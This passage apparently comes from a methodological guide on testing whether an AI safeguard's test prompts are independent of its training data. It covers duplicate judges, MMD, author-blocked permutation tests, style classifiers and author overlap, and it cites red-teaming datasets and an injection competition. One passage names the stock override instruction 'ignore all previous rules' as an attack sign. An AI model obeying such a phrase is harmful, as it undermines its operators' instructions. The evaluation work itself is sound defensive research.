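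A judge needs to be calibrated against human labels to measure how often it is wrong. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. Their judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. Each of these rates is rough because it is based on only about 20 pairs.

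Once the analyst knows the judge's error rates, the share of true duplicates is easy to estimate:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of duplicates caught − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 12% of pairs, catches 80% of duplicates and wrongly flags 5% of non-duplicates, the true share of duplicates is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. The correction matters far more when duplicates are rare. If the true share were 1%, the same judge would flag nearly 6% of pairs, and most of those flags would be wrong.

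For each pair of safety prompts, a judge should say whether the two make the same harmful request and whether they use the same scenario or template. For the locksmith and bank teller prompts in the earlier example, the answer would be no to the first question and yes to the second. The judge should see same-vendor and cross-vendor pairs in random order without labels. Some pairs should come from lower in the similarity search's ranking, so that the analyst can see what the search missed. Language models sometimes refuse to read harmful prompts, so the analyst should count the refusals and have people judge those pairs.

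Even pairs with very similar embeddings are often not duplicates. In the Olmo search, almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but only 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8 were. The exact figures won't carry over to attack prompts or to another embedding model.

### Comparing the sets as wholes

Nearest neighbours show whether individual test prompts have close relatives in the training data, but they can miss a broader similarity, such as two sets that contain the same scenarios in the same proportions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two whole sets. It uses functions that give each prompt a score that varies smoothly with its embedding, and compares the average scores of the two sets. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines MMD as the largest difference in averages that any scoring function in a chosen class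 can produce.

Nobody has to search through the functions. With a suitable class, the square of the distance depends only on a kernel k(a, b), a formula for the similarity of two items. For m prompts x in one set and n prompts y in the other, the usual estimate is:

MMD² = [1 / m(m−1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n−1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the comparison of a prompt with itself. MMD² is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the two sets come from the same distribution, prompts from different sets are as alike as prompts from the same set, so the result is close to zero and can be slightly negative by chance.

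A common kernel is the Gaussian, k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²), where |a − b| is the distance between the two embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so the kernel becomes exp(−(1 − cos(a, b)) / σ²) and depends only on cosine similarity. σ controls how close two prompts must be to count as alike, and if it is very small, only near-copies count. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which applies MMD to machine-generated creative works, sets σ to the median distance between all pairs in the combined sample. The analyst must use the same kernel and σ for every comparison, because MMD² values from different kernels are not comparable, as *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out.

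Like nearest-neighbour similarity, MMD needs a baseline. Suppose the four MMD² values are as follows (the figures are again invented, and here a smaller number means closer sets):

| | Vendor A's training prompts | Vendor B's training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's test prompts | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Vendor B's test prompts | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Each vendor's tests are closer to its own training data than to the other vendor's by 0.06, so the average difference is also 0.06. Each difference alone depends partly on how similar the prompts within each training set are to one another. Averaging the two differences cancels this effect and leaves only the similarities between test and training prompts.

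The choice of baseline can determine whether a test set looks independent of the training data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. With a small embedding model, similarity was 0.19 among the benchmark prompts and 0.055 between those prompts and the user queries. A method based on word counts gave almost the same figures, 0.18 and 0.057. MMD and a second distance measure also separated the benchmarks from the queries. If an analyst used ordinary traffic as the baseline, almost any two sets of attacks would therefore look related just because both ask for harmful things.

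Kaur also found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020). Attack sets by different makers can evidently differ considerably, so a single outside set is an unreliable baseline for a normal distance. The queries represent ordinary use, and Kaur says the results don't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

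MMD can miss a small number of near-copies because it compares averages. Twenty near-copies in a test set of 2,000 will hardly change those averages, but they will be at the top of a nearest-neighbour search's list of close pairs.

### Testing the excess by shuffling authors

An excess of 0.11 could be an accident of which authors happened to write for which vendor. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce an excess that large. The usual MMD test checks whether two sets differ, and that is the wrong question here. With enough prompts, any two real collections will differ detectably, and with few prompts a failure to find a difference doesn't show that the sets are the same. The analyst wants to know whether the tests are closer to their own vendor's training data than to the other vendor's. The test for that goes as follows:

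1. Calculate each test prompt's similarity to its nearest neighbour in A's training sample and in B's. These numbers stay fixed from here on.
2. Calculate the same-vendor excess, 0.11 in the example.
3. Put all the test authors from both vendors in one pool and randomly relabel them as A's or B's, keeping the number of authors per vendor the same. All of an author's test prompts move together.
4. Calculate the excess again with the new labels.
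5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and count how often the shuffled excess is at least as large as the real one.

If b of w shuffles reach the real value, the p-value is (b + 1) / (w + 1). Suppose each vendor has 12 test authors, the real excess is 0.11, and 4 of 999 shuffles produce an excess at least that large. The p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Some software leaves out the added 1 and can report a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that this is wrong because the real arrangement is one of the possible arrangements, so at least one arrangement always reaches the real value. The same procedure works for MMD, with the average difference in MMD² in place of the excess.

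The shuffle must keep each author's prompts together. Suppose one of A's authors wrote 150 of its 600 test prompts, all with a scenario that also appears in A's training data. If the analyst shuffles single prompts, those 150 spread almost evenly between the two vendors every time. The shuffled excess then stays close to zero, so the real excess looks far too large to be chance, even though most of it comes from one person. If the 150 move together, large excesses occur more often in the shuffles, and the p-value rises.

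Statisticians know this rule from other fields. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) requires each shuffle to keep a cluster together when all its members have the same label, as all of an author's prompts do here. *Multi-level block permutation* reports that shuffling blocks keeps false positives under control even when observations depend strongly on one another, but makes real effects somewhat harder to detect.

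Having few authors severely limits how small the p-value can be. Five authors per vendor allow only 252 arrangements, so the p-value can't go below about 0.004. With three per vendor there are 20 arrangements and the minimum is 0.05, and with two the minimum is 1/6. These limits hold however many prompts the authors wrote. If a machine filled in templates to make the prompts, the template is the natural block. Authors who used the same template belong in one block.

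A small p-value shows that the excess is unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large it is or what caused it. The cause could still be a difference in subject.

### Shared subjects and hidden templates

Comparing two vendors controls for the similarity that all attacks share, but not for each vendor's specialisation. Suppose A writes mostly about fraud and B mostly about weapons, in both their training and their test sets. Each vendor's test prompts will then be closer to its own training prompts than to the other vendor's, because they share a topic. This could account for the whole excess of 0.11, even if no author, template or seed dataset connected a vendor's two sets.

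Of the five benchmarks that Bennion and colleagues studied, GretelAI concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. The typical prompt had over 700 characters in these two benchmarks, but between 55 and 136 in the other three. An analyst who compared the benchmarks without matching prompts by subject and length could easily mistake these differences for differences in their makers' habits.

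If the sets are properly matched, the mix of subjects should already be the same. As a check, the analyst can search for each test prompt's neighbours only among training prompts in the same category and of similar length, then recalculate the excess. If it falls from 0.11 to 0.02, most of the excess came from differences in subject or length. If it falls only to 0.10, the vendors differ in some other way, which the analyst may be able to identify from the judge's answers about scenarios and templates.

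A prompt's subject can't be cleanly separated from its vendor's habits, and very narrow categories would hide those habits just as overly strict matching would. For example, if A's instructions steer its fraud writers towards forged cheques, comparing forged-cheque prompts only with each other would hide that preference. It is better to report the excess within both broad and narrow harm categories, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of categories.

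The opposite error is harder to notice. Embeddings can miss a shared template when the subject changes, as with the locksmith and the bank teller. If a vendor built a test set from the same ten templates as the training data but gave every template a new subject, the same-vendor excess could be close to zero. The vendor might do this without intending to deceive anyone, since asking writers to cover new subjects is a natural way to produce a new test.

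One possible remedy is to remove the subject before embedding. A language model could replace the specific details in each prompt with general labels, so both examples become something like "a former [occupation] is writing [a book] and wants an accurate account of [a crime]". The analyst then embeds these outlines and repeats the procedure. The model's phrasing will make all the outlines more alike, but it should affect both vendors about equally, so they can still be compared. This approach would need a trial on pairs with known templates before use. Wording and punctuation can also survive a change of subject, and tests of style measure these directly.

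### Whether similar training prompts raise the score

Suppose the excess survives all these checks. It still might not affect the safeguard's score, and the best evidence on that point comes from coding and reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues split three of their benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items from both. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied worked answers for the training items. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the half whose items had no duplicates in this training:

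| Training | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 46.4 | 36.9 |
| Exact duplicates of the other half | 87.3 | 48.8 | 43.4 |
| Semantic duplicates of the other half | 86.0 to 87.9 | 53.6 | 28.4 to 36.8 |
| Similar items that were not duplicates | 65.3 to 68.6 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the held-out MuSR items by 20 to 22 points, about as much as exact copies did. Accuracy on another set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR. But the model was barely better than guessing on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the held-out items by 7 points, and accuracy on a different coding benchmark also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates didn't help, and the most heavily altered ones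 lowered accuracy.

The gains also appeared with a smaller share of duplicates. The researchers trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. This matched their estimate of how often duplicates of an MBPP problem occur in Olmo's real data. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than those trained without them. For Olmo, this was partly because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

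Training on items that were merely similar brought no such gain. The researchers trained on the items closest to each benchmark by cosine similarity, excluding duplicates. Accuracy barely changed on MuSR or MBPP and fell by 14 points on ZebraLogic. A high nearest-neighbour similarity is therefore not enough to show that a score is inflated.

This result has limits. The closest items to MuSR were not very similar to it, with similarities of only about 0.4 and no puzzles of its kind among them. On MBPP, the score with semantic duplicates was 4.8 points higher than with the similar items, about one standard error if the two measurements are treated as independent. The experiment doesn't rule out a gain from prompts that are much closer than these without being duplicates, such as prompts made from the same template.

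The MuSR case closely resembles that of a vendor supplying both training data and tests in one respect, because the researchers made the duplicates with the benchmark's own generation process, using the same templates and example items. The training and held-out mysteries had different plots but came from the same process, so the large gain may have come partly from learning how that process builds a mystery.

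It is unclear how far these coding results apply to safeguards. A coding model has to produce a working program, and a program for a related problem may be of no use. A safeguard only has to decide whether to block a prompt, and resemblance to known attacks could be enough for that, so similar prompts that are not duplicates might raise a detection rate even though they did not help with coding. A same-vendor excess of 0.11 is compatible with a large exposure effect or none, and only retraining without the vendor's data can measure the effect.

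## Testing whether prompts reveal their source through style

A vendor's writers may share small habits, such as frequent use of semicolons, as well as templates. Embeddings can miss both when the subject changes. Style here means the choices of form that a writer or a text-generating model repeats across subjects.

An analyst can test for a vendor's style with two kinds of classifier. In a separation test, the analyst trains a classifier to tell the vendor's training prompts from its test prompts. For a source classifier, the analyst trains it to tell several vendors' training prompts apart, then counts how many of the new test prompts it assigns to the suspected vendor. Either classifier will use differences in subject matter if its inputs contain them, so the analyst has to control those inputs.

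### Features of style

| Feature | What to count | A habit it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | Words such as "the", "but" and "would", per 1,000 words | "Could you" where others write "can you" |
| Character sequences | Every run of three to five characters, including spaces | British spellings |
| Punctuation | Each mark, and its neighbours | A semicolon before the last instruction |
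| Length | Words per sentence and per prompt | Prompts of almost exactly 80 words |
| Layout | Line breaks, lists, capitals, quotation marks | A numbered list of conditions |
| Openings | The first three to five words | "I'm a retired" |

In *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey of research on identifying authors, Wang (2023) argues that no feature is inherently independent of topic, not even function words. In one study Wang describes, of Greek newspaper articles by two authors, four of the ten frequent function words depended on whether the article was about culture or politics. But when the researchers kept only 22 measures that seemed neutral, a classifier could no longer tell the two topics apart (its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 49%), while its accuracy at telling the authors apart fell only from 96% to 93%. Choosing features this way can therefore remove most of the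 information about topic and keep most of the information about style, at least for long articles by two people.

The features that work best within one domain may not work best across domains. Another study in the survey sorted three-character sequences into ten types. On news from a single domain, sequences from the middle of words were among the best at identifying authors (61% accuracy), and those with a punctuation mark in the middle were the worst (12%). On newspaper columns that crossed domains, the punctuation sequences were the best (46%). An analyst who picks features by how well they separate vendors on fraud prompts could therefore end up with features that reflect the topic of fraud rather than the vendor's style.

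A single prompt gives little evidence of style. In a German benchmark that Wang cites, a score for deciding whether two texts had the same author rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to nearly 1 at 900 words. Many attack prompts are closer to 25 words. But the analyst is testing a whole set, and a classifier that is often wrong about single prompts can still produce a clear result over several hundred.

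Embeddings can also represent style if their training rewards it. In the usual method, a model sees a text, another text by the same author and a text by someone else, and learns to place the two by the same author closer together. Since people tend to write about the same things, the model can do this by learning topics. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to prevent that with comments from 100 Reddit forums, by taking the other author's comment from the same conversation. They measured AUC, here the probability that the model rates a same-author pair as more alike than a different-author pair:

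| Other author's comment in training | Tested on random comments | Tested within one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| From the same conversation | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Once topic was no help, the model trained on random comparisons scored little better than guessing (0.5). The other model had scored lower at first, but its score barely fell. The resulting embeddings responded to details such as punctuation and whether an apostrophe was straight or curly. *StyleDistance* (2024) instead trains on synthetic examples that express the same content in different styles. It warns that LUAR, an existing authorship embedding, is not independent of content, so an analyst shouldn't assume that an embedding trained on authorship measures style.

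### Keeping subject matter out of the test

One way to hold the subject constant is to mask topic words with placeholders before running the classifier. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) chooses which words to mask by part of speech. Nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs carry most of the topic, while pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions have a mostly grammatical role. With all the topic words masked, the locksmith prompt becomes "I'm a [adjective] [noun] [verb] my [noun]. [Verb] how I [verb] a [noun]'s [noun], and [verb] every [noun] [adjective]."

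That may be more masking than the test needs. Wang's survey includes a study of newspaper columns in which masking only proper nouns raised accuracy at identifying authors across topics from 70% to 80%, apparently because names had been misleading the classifier. Masking all common nouns instead left accuracy at 69%. On film reviews, where every text had the same general subject, masking common nouns lowered accuracy by 14 points. Wang concludes that proper nouns are the safest words to remove and that masking any other class of words should first be tested on the data being analyzed. For attack prompts, the analyst could start by masking the names of people, places and products, then add terms for particular weapons, drugs and crimes.

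To check the masking, the analyst trains the same type of classifier to predict the harm category of the masked prompts. If the classifier does better than guessing, the prompts still contain some information about their subject, and the analyst should mask more or rely on matching.

If matching the harm categories exactly, as before, would discard too many prompts, the analyst can weight the prompts instead. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) describes a classifier test that uses such weights. Suppose fraud makes up 60% of the vendor's training prompts and 20% of its test prompts, and weapons make up the rest. Each fraud prompt in the test set counts three times (0.6/0.2) and each weapons prompt counts half (0.4/0.8), which gives both sets the same mix. If the sets are alike within each category, any classifier has an expected weighted accuracy of 50%. Weighting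 can't correct for a category that one set lacks, and a category with only a few prompts gets weights so large that those prompts dominate the result.

### Separating the vendor's training prompts from its test prompts

Friedman, in *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*, proposed in 2003 that a classifier could test whether two samples differ. If they come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on new examples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out a simple version based on accuracy. For a vendor's prompts, it works like this:

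1. Take equal numbers of the vendor's training and test prompts, and label each one with its set.
2. Shuffle them and put some aside, with equal numbers from each set.
3. Train a classifier on the others to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the prompts put aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%.

If the sets are the same, each held-out prompt is like a coin toss, so for n prompts the standard error of the accuracy is:

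standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 1 / (2√n)

With 400 held-out prompts, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 58% is 8 points above chance, or 3.2 standard errors, which would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 tests. The two sets almost certainly differ, but not by much, since a classifier could score 58% by recognising 16 prompts in every 100 and guessing the other 84. The analyst should therefore report the accuracy as well as its significance.

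The formula assumes that the held-out prompts are independent, which is false if eight people wrote all 400. To avoid overstating the result, the analyst should keep each author's prompts on one side of the split, so that the classifier is tested only on authors it hasn't seen. To find the range of chance results, the analyst can then shuffle the labels while keeping each author's prompts together and, as Friedman describes, retrain the classifier after each shuffle.

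Accuracy near 50% means only that this classifier cannot tell the sets apart. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a 160-million-parameter classifier to tell GPT-4o's answers to a set of prompts from those of another chat model, DeepSeek-V3. It was wrong 48.7% of the time, so the answers seemed indistinguishable. A much stronger classifier, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, was wrong only 30% of the time. The test is therefore worth running with both a simple word-count classifier and a strong language model.

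With a small held-out set, the test can also miss a difference. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 55%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives about a 26% chance of a significant result (at the 5% level) with 100 held-out prompts, 64% with 400, and 94% with 1,000.

Although an accuracy of 50% is a good result in most uses of this method, here it is a warning, because it suggests that the test set closely resembles the training data. But high accuracy is not good evidence of independence. If a vendor reused all its templates and added an extra full stop to the end of every test prompt, a classifier would separate the sets perfectly. Filling the same templates with new subjects would have a similar effect. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied their test to machine learning papers, it distinguished papers on different topics in every trial, with fewer than 400 held-out papers each time. It found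 a difference between two samples of papers on the same topic in only 0.2% of trials. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples that the classifier labelled most confidently, which would quickly reveal the extra full stop.

### Identifying the vendor behind a test set

The separation test also can't tell whether a similarity is specific to one vendor. If all vendors write in much the same way, A's training and test prompts will be hard to separate, but so will A's and B's. A source classifier deals with this because it has to learn what distinguishes the vendors. The analyst trains it on equal numbers of training prompts from each vendor, matched and masked as before, and then applies it to test sets that it has never seen. These are invented results for three vendors:

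| Prompts | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's tests | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Vendor B's tests | 11% | 80% | 9% |
| Other-source set | 12% | 47% | 41% |

The classifier assigns 85% of A's tests to A but only 12% of the other-source set, so it is not simply labeling everything A. The 12% is a better baseline than the 33% expected from guessing, because the classifier must assign every prompt to one of its classes, and prompts from an unknown source are rarely spread evenly across them. A second outside set is useful in case the first happens to resemble A's style.

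It also helps to know how often the classifier recognises A's prompts when they certainly are A's. Suppose it assigns 90% of A's held-out training prompts to A. The correction used earlier for the judge of duplicates then gives a rough estimate of how much of the test set is in A's usual style:

(0.85 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12) = 0.94

By this measure, about 94% of A's tests resemble its training prompts. The estimate relies on the remaining tests behaving like the other-source set, which the analyst can't verify. It also doesn't show whether the style is common to the whole firm or only to a few authors who wrote for both sets.

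A source classifier can give misleading results when the vendors' material overlaps. Mansour and Heckel describe two datasets that mix the same two kinds of text in different proportions. A classifier will learn to assign each kind of text to whichever dataset contains more of it, and so misclassify that kind of text when it comes from the other dataset. If A and B both rewrite AdvBench prompts, and A does so more often, the classifier may assign all such prompts to A, including those in a test set from a fourth firm unconnected to A.

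### Experiments on recognisable datasets

Image researchers used source classifiers well before anyone applied them to prompts. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced an experiment called "Name That Dataset", in which a model has to identify which research collection an image came from. Models did this well. They also found that a model trained on one collection tended to do badly on others. The field spent the next decade building larger and more varied collections.

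In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with three of these newer collections, each containing millions of images. After training on a million images from each, their model identified an image's source correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a tiny model with about 7,000 parameters was right 72.4% of the time. When they tried every combination of three collections from a pool of six, accuracy was always above 62%.

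Liu and He also created fake datasets by drawing several random samples from a single collection. Models could tell the samples apart only by memorising which image belonged to which sample, and this became unworkable as the samples grew. An analyst can apply the same control to prompts by removing duplicates from one vendor's training prompts, splitting them randomly in half, and running the separation test on the two halves. If accuracy on held-out prompts is well above 50%, something is wrong with the procedure.

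Mansour and Heckel repeated the experiment with text from seven collections of web pages that developers use to train language models. All seven come from the same public archive, Common Crawl, and their makers cleaned them in broadly similar ways, by removing duplicates and low-quality pages. For each comparison, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter classifier on 160 million tokens per collection and tested it on 8,192 new passages from each. The classifier identified the source of passages from C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb 74.8% of the time. With five collections, it was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

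People are much worse than the classifier at telling which dataset a passage came from. Two machine learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb, then tried to sort 50 new passages from each. They averaged 63% accuracy, while the classifier scored about 88% on the same two collections. If an experienced analyst reads a vendor's two prompt sets and notices nothing in common, that is therefore fairly weak evidence that the sets are independent.

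To find out what the classifier was using, Mansour and Heckel changed the C4 and FineWeb passages in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version:

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the structure | 83.2% |
| Rewritten more freely | 79.5% |
| Rewritten freely, with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Original wording, without line breaks, lists or extra spaces | 72.4% |
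| Word counts only | 63.5% |

When GPT-4o-mini changed the wording but kept the layout, the classifier lost only 4 to 8 points, so the exact words can't have mattered much. Formatting mattered more, but Mansour and Heckel conclude that format, vocabulary and content all contribute.

These traces also carried over into models trained on the collections. The researchers took three public models, each trained on a different collection, and had each generate text from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original web pages correctly identified the model's training collection for 89.15% of the generated passages, almost the same as its 89.76% accuracy on real pages. A vendor that trains a prompt generator on its writers' past work and uses it to produce a new test could therefore carry much of their style into that test, even if they write none of it themselves.

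Training on a single collection can also make a model perform worse on text from others. Mansour and Heckel trained small models on each collection and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On FineWeb pages, perplexity was 39.2 for a model trained on C4 and 34.4 for one trained on FineWeb. It was 34.8 for a model trained on an equal mixture of all seven collections, which included far less FineWeb text. If safeguards behave similarly, adding more vendors to the training data would reduce dependence on any one of them with little loss of performance, but predicting web text is a very different task from detecting attacks.

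The percentages may not carry over to prompts either. The passages in these collections average between 477 and 1,235 tokens, and a vendor is unlikely to supply 160 million tokens of attacks. However, research datasets of prompts seem easy to recognise, since a classifier in Fomin's study identified them with 96.6% accuracy.

### When a safeguard can use style

A recognisable style can raise a safeguard's score only if it helps the safeguard predict the label, which is harmful or harmless. Consider a single habit, such as the opening "I'm a retired". If h is the share of training prompts that are harmful, a is the share of harmful prompts with this opening and b is the share of harmless prompts with it, then:

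P(harmful | opening) = ha / [ha + (1 − h)b]

Suppose half the training prompts are harmful, and a three-word opening occurs in 8% of the harmful prompts, all from one vendor, and in 0.2% of the harmless ones. A prompt with this opening is then harmful with probability 0.08/0.082, or about 98%, so a safeguard could do well on the vendor's tests by learning to flag the opening. If the vendor had also supplied enough harmless prompts in the same style that 8% of all harmless prompts had the opening, the probability would be 50%, the same as for any other prompt. The opening would then not help the safeguard detect harmful prompts, however easily a source classifier could recognise it.

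The risk is therefore greatest when a vendor supplies only attacks and the harmless examples come from elsewhere, such as ordinary user traffic. Any stylistic habit of that vendor then predicts that a prompt is labeled harmful, as a dataset's format often did in Fomin's study.

Data for training safeguards that check a model's answers has a similar imbalance. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted refusals among the answers to harmful prompts in two widely used research datasets. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of 21,286 such answers were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". Most of these labels are probably correct, since a plain refusal is harmless. But training on this data does almost nothing to make a safeguard distinguish the wording of a refusal from the absence of harmful content.

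The imbalance probably comes from how people make such data. They often get harmless answers from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without it. Aegis2, a third dataset, adds 5,200 synthetic safe answers that do more than refuse. Some offer other kinds of help, explain the possible harm or move the conversation to a safer topic. Feng and colleagues studied answers in datasets rather than prompts from vendors, but a developer could apply the same remedy to a vendor's prompts by commissioning harmless ones from the same writers, with the same instructions and templates.

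The analyst can estimate how much style could contribute by training a small classifier on all of the safeguard's training data to predict harm from masked text alone. Suppose that, with a false positive rate of 5%, it detects 70% of the harmful prompts in A's test and 35% of those in a test set from another source. Some of the patterns it has learned will be real signs of an attack, whoever writes the prompt. For example, an instruction to ignore all previous rules survives masking fairly well. But such signs should appear in both test sets, so the 35-point gap is a warning that A's writing habits could be raising the safeguard's score. No analysis of the prompts can rule out the possibility that the safeguard itself relies on the harmful content and ignores those habits.

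### False alarms from dates, formatting and translation

Prompts from the same period can resemble each other whoever wrote them. Researchers had the same problem when they tried to tell from a model's behaviour whether it had trained on a given text. They often compared older texts that the model had probably seen with newer ones that it couldn't have. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* shows that a classifier based on word counts could separate such groups without using the model. The words it relied on most were mainly years. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), a similar classifier had an AUC of 75.3% on research papers from different periods, slightly better than the 74.5% of the best published method that used the model.

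If A's training prompts are from 2026 and B's are from 2024, a source classifier may learn to recognise text from 2026 and assign any recent test set to A. Masking years and product names will help. A set from another source, written in the same months as A's tests, can provide a further check, because the classifier should not assign it to A. Changes in personal style are probably a smaller problem, because most vendors' training and test sets will be much less than nine years apart. In another German benchmark in Wang's survey, a score for recognising that two texts had the same author fell from 0.90 for texts up to a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine or ten years apart.

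Formatting can reveal which software produced a dataset rather than who wrote it. One of the collections that Mansour and Heckel studied was especially easy to recognise because the text extractor often put blank lines between sentences. A vendor's writing tool might turn straight apostrophes into curly ones or leave a space at the end of each prompt. The analyst should run the tests twice, once on the text as the safeguard received it and once after standardising these details. If the vendor's prompts stand out only in the first run, the similarity is trivial, but the safeguard could still have learned it. The developer can fix that by standardising all its training data in the same way.

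Translated prompts can cause false alarms because translation software leaves its own stylistic patterns in the text. If A and an unrelated firm both translate English prompts into Korean with the same program, and the other vendors employ Korean writers, a source classifier may assign the unrelated firm's prompts to A. The analyst can check for this by translating another vendor's English prompts with the same program and seeing whether the classifier assigns them to A.

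Translation doesn't reliably hide a common origin. Wang cites a study of literary translations in which a method based on frequent words usually identified the original author but not the translator. So if a vendor translates its own English training prompts to make a Korean test, some of the original style may remain. A classifier trained only on English is unlikely to detect it, so the analyst should translate both sets into one language before comparing them.

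### False reassurance from paraphrasing

A vendor might run its prompts through a language model before delivery, perhaps to correct the grammar or make a test look new. How much style this removes depends on how freely the model rewrites. In one experiment that Wang describes, a classifier predicted writers' first languages from their English essays. Its accuracy was 88.9% on the original essays and 85.1% after people made only the necessary corrections. Accuracy fell to 64.9% after a language model corrected the essays without restrictions, and to 28.7% after a full paraphrase.

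Suppose a source classifier assigns 85% of A's tests to A, but only 20% after paraphrasing. The paraphrased prompts still make the same requests with the same scenarios, so a safeguard that learned those requests and scenarios from the training data would have the same advantage as before. The low figure would be reassuring only if the test and training sets shared nothing but style. A search for semantic duplicates should still find any reworded training prompts, so the analyst shouldn't replace it with a style test.

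The analyst can also test whether differences between sources survive paraphrasing. Mansour and Heckel rewrote the training passages too and trained a new classifier on them instead of reusing the original, which is partly why accuracy remained so high. The analyst can do the same by having one model paraphrase every vendor's training and test prompts with identical instructions, then retraining the source classifier. All the prompts will then have that model's style, so the classifier can't rely on which vendors used a language model to write theirs. If it still assigns most of A's test prompts to A, but few of the prompts from other sources, A's training and test sets share more than wording, such as a scenario or the order in which demands appear in the prompts.

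## Grouping prompts by author and vendor

A vendor's training and test prompts may be similar in style because the same people wrote both. If the vendor kept author codes, the analyst can check this by counting. Otherwise, the analyst has to look for groups of prompts that might share an author, which gives much weaker evidence.

### Counting the authors who wrote for both sets

Suppose 30 people wrote a vendor's 600 test prompts. Twelve of them also wrote training prompts, and those twelve wrote 420 of the test prompts. The overlap is 40% by author (12/30) and 70% by prompt (420/600).

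Overlap by prompt usually matters more than overlap by author, because every prompt counts equally towards the detection rate. If the safeguard detects 90% of the 420 prompts by familiar authors and 70% of the other 180, its overall detection rate is 84% (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70%). Overlap by author is more useful for planning the next test, since it shows how many writers the vendor would have to replace.

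Overlap measured by author can differ greatly from overlap measured by prompt, because a few people often write most of the prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 attacks that Anthropic collected from 324 crowdworkers, about 50 of whom wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the Gray Swan competition, where the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. If those 50 had also written a developer's training prompts, the overlap would be about 11% by author and about 88% by prompt.

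Neither figure reflects how much each person contributed to the training data. Someone who wrote three training prompts probably had very little effect on the safeguard, so the analyst should also calculate the overlap for authors who wrote at least, say, 50.

The 18 new authors may write harder prompts, which could explain the 20-point gap between familiar and new authors without any effect of familiarity.

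### Experiments with unseen authors

The author-level evidence largely begins with Geva and colleagues, who found a way to separate familiarity from difficulty. Their three datasets were OpenBookQA (science questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran four experiments with BERT:

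| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Authors | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without author codes | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with author codes | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Recognition of prolific authors (F1) | 0.8 for the top author | 0.76 to 0.91 | Below 0.5 |
| Change for groups of unseen authors, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |
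| Change for single unseen authors, in points | −13.5 to +8.2 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −3.0 to +4.6 |
| Gain from adding back some of an author's items | 10 to 20 points | 10 to 20 points | Very small |

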